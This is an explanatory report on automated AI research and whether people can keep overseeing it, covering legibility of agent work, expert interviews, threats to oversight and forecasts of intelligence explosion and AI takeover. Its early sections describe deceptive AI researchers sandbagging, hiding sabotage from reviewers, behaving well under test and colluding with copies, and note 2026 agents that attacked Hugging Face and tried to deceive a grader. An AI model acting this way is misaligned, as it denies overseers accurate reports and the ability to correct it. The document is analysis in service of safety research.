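How much checking is enough also depends on whether the AI is trying to get things right. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside and argue that AI research could still mislead people badly. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name. A human researcher would be very unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it, even though it is trivial to fix.

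Training on reviewers' approval can also make honest mistakes harder to find, because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers overlook.

People still have good ways to catch a mistaken AI's errors. These errors don't depend on whether anyone is watching, so checking a random sample of its work gives a fair estimate of how common the visible ones are. Outside experts, different models and repeated experiments can reveal others. Such an AI's explanations are useful evidence even if they are sometimes wrong.

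An AI that misleads on purpose can behave well when it suspects a test, and put its sabotage where it expects no one to look. It can also hold back good ideas, which leaves no fault for a reviewer to find. If its checkers are copies with the same aim, they may deliberately let its sabotage pass. Carlsmith compares checking such an AI's work to reviewing the work of an employee who wants the company to fail. He notes that the good record of scientific review comes from fields that rarely faced sabotage.

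Many of the 2026 incidents fall between these cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive a grader, but apparently to pass a test rather than to gain long-term power over people. Such an agent may report honestly when honesty doesn't affect its score, so a good record on ungraded work is weak evidence that its reports on graded work are honest.

If developers can't rule out deliberate deception, Carlsmith would accept research from an AI only where people can check the work thoroughly, and only until they find a better arrangement. He calls even this "quite scary". Under these limits, developers could use experiments that people can repeat and proofs that a computer can check, but they couldn't rely on the AI's own account of whether its successor is safe, which is the question people most want help with.

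### What it costs to make research readable

If people can't keep up with agents' research, developers could try to make it easier to follow, most simply by requiring explanations. Before each attempt, Chen and colleagues' agents had to write a short paper on the method, with its motivation, its data and at least five references. The agents could not change the paper after seeing the results, so they couldn't invent a better reason afterwards. A monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper or the paper left out an important detail.

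This gives an overseer something much shorter to read than the full record. Even so, reading 1,601 papers at 15 minutes each would take one person ten weeks of full-time work.

The legibility training that Wen and colleagues suggest would go further. Agents might then earn a reward such as

performance + λ × legibility,

where λ is a number the developer chooses. Suppose one method scores 0.97 for performance and 0.6 for legibility, and another scores 0.90 and 0.8. The agent will prefer the more readable method only if λ is above 0.35, since it gives up 0.07 in performance for 0.2 in legibility. A company in a close race would be tempted to set λ lower.

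It is unknown how much a demand for clarity would hurt agents' results. A fixed workflow held back Wen and colleagues' agents, which suggests that restrictions can hurt results considerably, but a demand for clarity is a different restriction. Chen and colleagues did not test how their agents would have done without the papers, but they found that more complicated methods scored no better, on the whole, than simpler ones from the same stage of a run. For problems like theirs, preferring simple methods might therefore sacrifice little performance. It would sacrifice more if the best method worked for reasons that nobody could state simply.

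Developers also need a way to score legibility. If they use readers' approval, agents may learn to write convincing but wrong explanations, as the models in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment did. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a better measure for summaries. Agents would condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and a separate agent that had read only those papers would try to predict the conclusions of the rest of the research. A summary that left out something important would lead to wrong predictions. To find out whether the papers also help people, developers would have to repeat the test with human readers, which would be much slower.

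### Understanding an explanation or relying on it

Suppose all of this works and an AI gives people a correct explanation of how another AI behaves. In the invented case of the model that earned partial credit during training, the explanation might be that the model learned to recognise which checks are easy to pass without solving the problem. An overseer who believes this explanation has a true belief about the model but may not understand it.

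An overseer who understands the explanation can apply it to new cases. They can work out that the model will be least reliable for customers who write few checks, and that adding checks the model can't predict should help. An overseer who merely trusts the explanation has to ask the AI what it implies. If a later round of training changed the model, the overseer who understood the explanation could notice that the model's behaviour no longer fitted it, while the one who trusted it would go on believing it until the AI said otherwise.

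Researchers could measure how much understanding an explanation gives people. They would show it to one group and not to another, then ask both groups and the AI to predict the model's behaviour in new situations. If the explanation brought people close to the AI's accuracy, they would have gained real understanding. If the AI predicted well but people with the explanation did no better than those without it, the explanation would not have passed on the AI's understanding. Researchers should also give some participants a false but equally plausible explanation, to find out whether people can tell the difference.

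Relying on an explanation can still be reasonable. Nobody personally understands every drug they take or every bridge they cross, and mathematicians already use the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing why it works. But the mathematicians have a small, well-tested program that checks each step of the proof. For explanations of AI behaviour, people have only imperfect monitors, experiments and the track record of the AI that supplied the explanation.

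Researchers may also have little choice but to let AI do the understanding. Pachocki doubts that they will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. Bowkis and colleagues add that this help could be arguments that people can't follow. People could still test such a theory's predictions, but they would have to ask the AI what the theory predicted for each new case.

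## What researchers expect, and where they disagree

Nobody has yet run a laboratory in which AI does most of the understanding, so predictions about how that would go rely partly on expert judgement. Two teams have each interviewed 25 experts about automated AI research or the oversight of AI. Several prominent people have also published forecasts, with dates more than a decade apart.

### Twenty-five researchers on automated AI research

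Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up every other danger. Seventeen feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

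One company researcher described how understanding might be lost in stages. People would stop being able to say how a model works, and then the model would stop reasoning in readable text. Finally, it would do things it couldn't explain to people, just as a 10-year-old couldn't follow an account of how today's language models work. At that point, even an honest AI's explanations would be of little use to people. The researcher expected change to be gradual.

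Most interviewees expected AI to become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, then run whole research cycles. They disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' evaluations later had roughly this problem, dropping reasonable ideas after small tests.

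They also disagreed about remedies. Field and colleagues asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. A forecaster at a nonprofit pointed out that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while a more relevant limit, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. Others doubted that anyone could enforce red lines, or thought they would block useful work if set early and achieve nothing if set late. Almost everyone favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much of its research a company has automated.

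Outsiders may need such reports. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. (In their abstract, Field and colleagues give a higher figure, 17 of 25, which doesn't match this breakdown.)

### How oversight could get worse

In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute study from May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined the narrower question of what could happen to the methods people now use to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, most of which concern a few features of present systems.

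| What overseers rely on | Why it works today | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Models reason in readable text | New designs that reason internally |
| Actions | Many harmful actions are obvious | Work too complex for people to recognise the harm |
| Tests before release | Models have a limited ability to game them | Models that recognise tests and adjust |
| Memory and messages | Systems store and exchange text | Memories stored as numbers, or models that keep learning after release |
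| Internal activations | People can interpret many of them | Concepts that change during training or that people don't share |

Taylor and colleagues rated the likelihood and severity of these problems in the period before AI research is fully automated. A "likely" problem has a 55–75% chance of reaching the stated severity in that period. The highest severity rating is for problems that would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. They regard the chain of thought as the most informative source and say it is already under significant pressure. They consider tools for reading activations promising but not mature enough to replace it.

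Any one of these problems might never arise, but avoiding all of them is much less likely. If three of them each had a 55% chance of arising and were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 9%. If they had a common cause, such as one new architecture, that chance could be as high as 45%.

Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, describes today's oversight as "not great, not terrible". People can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, but Taylor thinks overseers may be "playing on easy-mode".

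The experts disagreed about several developments that would determine how hard oversight becomes. One was whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says this would remove one of the strongest current sources of oversight. Evidence since then slightly favours those who expect the change. In September, Redwood Research (2026) wrote that companies were beginning to explore architectures that reason internally, and asked them to report regularly, with outside verification, how much internal reasoning their designs allow.

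The researchers also disagreed about how far models will develop non-human concepts, and how much it would matter. If a model used a concept that people have no word for, a verbalizer might produce a fluent English description of something else.

The experts also disagreed about training models to be honest or to make their reasoning more transparent. Many thought that, with enough effort, this could become one of the main supports of oversight. But a model might learn to be honest only in situations like those in its training. Nobody yet knows how well that honesty would carry over to real use, including situations the training didn't cover, where people would most need honest answers.

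Taylor and colleagues advise developers to say which of these features each safety claim depends on, and to forecast whether those features will last. They warn that safety arguments could otherwise "silently expire".

### Forecasts of different events

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there is about a 60% chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. Clark argues that AI advances mostly through methodical engineering, in which researchers make a system larger, fix what breaks and repeat. Ideas that change the field come only occasionally. Agents are already good at much of this engineering work. On a benchmark of improving small models after their initial training, the best agents scored 25–28%, about half of the 51% that human developers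 had achieved.

Clark gave the lower figure for 2027 because AI had not yet shown much creativity. The mathematical evidence at the time included a project that ran a Gemini model on around 700 open problems. It produced 13 solutions, of which the mathematicians involved considered one interesting. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six months later. It only partly weakens Clark's reason for caution, because a computer can check a proof but can't tell whether a research direction is promising.

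Clark also worries that if AI systems set more of the research agenda, the way developers train models could change substantially, and people might lack the intuitions to know what the changes mean. Small errors could build up too. A method that keeps 99.9% of a model's alignment in each generation would keep about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. Fifty generations would take 25 years at two a year, but about a year at one a week.

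Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% are for almost the same date, but Clark's is for a model training its successor without help and Erdil's is for an explosion. The first could happen without the second if the successor were only slightly better. The two estimates are consistent if one in three such cases leads to an explosion by that date. Erdil's date of 2040 suggests that the two do disagree about the pace of automation, but by less than the percentages seem to show.

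Paul Christiano is more alarmed than either. He led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he speaks for himself. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, as people are today, and that nobody could stop them.

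Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026). He puts the chance of an actual AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). If both estimates assume the same pace of development, they imply about a 30% chance that such an AI, if built, would take over within the year.

Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion. The company that built it would then have to keep going even if it saw its models going wrong, so understanding the danger would be of little use.

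### How much of research can agents speed up?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who worked on the evaluations with Kirgis, doubt that agents will soon cause explosive progress. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they accept that agents can quickly improve anything with a clear score, such as the efficiency of existing systems. They don't think this amounts to broad self-improvement, because much of research needs judgement about which ideas to try and when to change course.

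They base their argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents make a share p of the work s times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up of half the work makes research only about twice as fast. If agents could speed up 95% of the work that much, research would go about 17 times as fast.

Much of the disagreement between Clark and the two Princeton researchers is over the size of p. Clark thinks most AI research is engineering, so p could be very large. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new obstacles to appear as agents remove the current ones. For example, few people foresaw how important building power supplies for data centres would be until companies had started spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the centres. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from two papers can't show how large p is,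 and they say it remains to be seen whether self-improvement even requires open-ended research.

### Why Pachocki wants a slowdown and an automated researcher

Pachocki combines views that other people hold separately. In September he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects present progress to lead to recursive self-improvement if it continues, and he no longer trusts models' written reasoning to reveal as much as it once did. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

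OpenAI is nevertheless still building an automated AI researcher. Pachocki gives several reasons:

- People will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI, for example by securing computer systems. He considers this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.
- Advances in alignment have usually come along with advances in capability. Nobody could monitor a chain of thought before there were models that reasoned in writing.
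- He believes a company can only stay at the frontier, and so influence how AI develops, if it automates its research.

One objection to the last reason is that every company can use it to justify going faster. Pachocki says that slowing down would require coordination. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that his essay appeared on the same day as OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. OpenAI had acted on the concern by pausing some training that summer, but it hasn't said what pace would be slow enough.

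Pachocki and Clark have also signed a joint position. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and partly mixed, but strong enough to act on. They cite an Anthropic figure for how much of the company's research and development AI carried out while people supervised it only at a high level. That share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. They warn that people could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems as they take less part in the work.

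### The premises behind the disagreements

Each dispute mostly concerns one of the four premises in Lermen's argument.

| Premise | A reason to accept it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will change too fast for people to study | Clark: most AI research is engineering, which agents do well | Narayanan and Kapoor: open-ended work and other bottlenecks will hold research back |
| People can't read enough to keep up | Taylor and colleagues: text may stop revealing how models reason | Chan and colleagues: agents leave fuller records than people do, and monitors can read them |
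| AI overseers won't be trustworthy in time | Bowkis and colleagues: even honest research agents could produce false assurance | Leike: people can check an AI researcher of about their own ability |
| People who don't understand can't recover from mistakes | Christiano: nobody could stop the systems after a takeover | Some of Field and colleagues' participants: change will be gradual, and people can adapt |

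None of these people thinks that humans must read everything, so they disagree less about reading than the calculation with 10,000 agents might suggest. They differ over whether the text agents produce will remain informative, which matters just as much when a machine reads it.

Leike, Pachocki and, in a sense, Christiano all want AI to help solve alignment. Christiano doubts that any single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and according to Patel, Christiano hopes AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion itself. The three disagree about how much has to be in place first. Christiano would start with security against theft and Pachocki with shared safety standards, while Leike puts more trust in present methods.

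How much the dates matter depends on the last premise. Someone who thinks people could correct their mistakes would treat a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as a reason to keep watching. But even Erdil's sceptical estimate would justify drastic precautions to someone who agrees with Christiano about the consequences.

### Who was asked, and what they stand to gain

The 20 out of 25 in Field and colleagues' interviews is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part. Depending on their views, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% to 97%. The invitations also went largely to people already interested in the subject. Some were found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops, recommendations and contacts from an AI safety programme.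 Field and colleagues wanted to collect a range of reasons rather than conduct a representative poll, and the interviews are much better evidence of the reasons researchers give.

The first author alone sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified people's positions for the charts. Nobody measured how often a second reader would have agreed.

Experts also share sources. Several interviewees relied on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, as does Clark. The formula for AI judges with correlated errors also applies to people. If the correlation between experts' errors were 0.3, for example, 25 experts would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

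Employers' interests affect both sides. A company that needs investors gains from the belief that its models will soon improve themselves. Field and colleagues heard that in academia, talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation or funding. Company researchers replied that they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. People who have left a leading company might help to separate knowledge from the employer's interests, since they had inside access and no longer work there. The four former employees in this study had mixed views. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are known for their scepticism, sought collaborators who did not all share it.

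Pachocki's call for a slowdown seems to go against OpenAI's commercial interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. But rules that applied to every company would also slow OpenAI's rivals, and a warning about a product's power can also serve as advertising.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has since said that he underestimated the time by about a factor of three. That would move the predicted date to around 2031, so the revised forecast can't be judged yet.

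Forecasts about narrower tasks have been more accurate, and some have been too cautious. In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* projected that agents might complete software tasks that take an expert a full working week by early 2027. One of Field and colleagues' participants expected something similar, with task length doubling every four months. By METR's measure, Claude Mythos Preview had reached a task length of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Another 1.3 doublings would bring that to a 40-hour working week, so both forecasts look about right or slightly too cautious. Greenblatt's forecast of how much AI would speed up research in 2026 was also well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

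But METR measures the length of test task at which a model succeeds half the time, which doesn't translate directly into work inside a company. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, so the comparable length for work that researchers handed over was only around three hours. Clark's forecast for 2028 requires agents to succeed at both kinds of work, without a person to step in when they fail.
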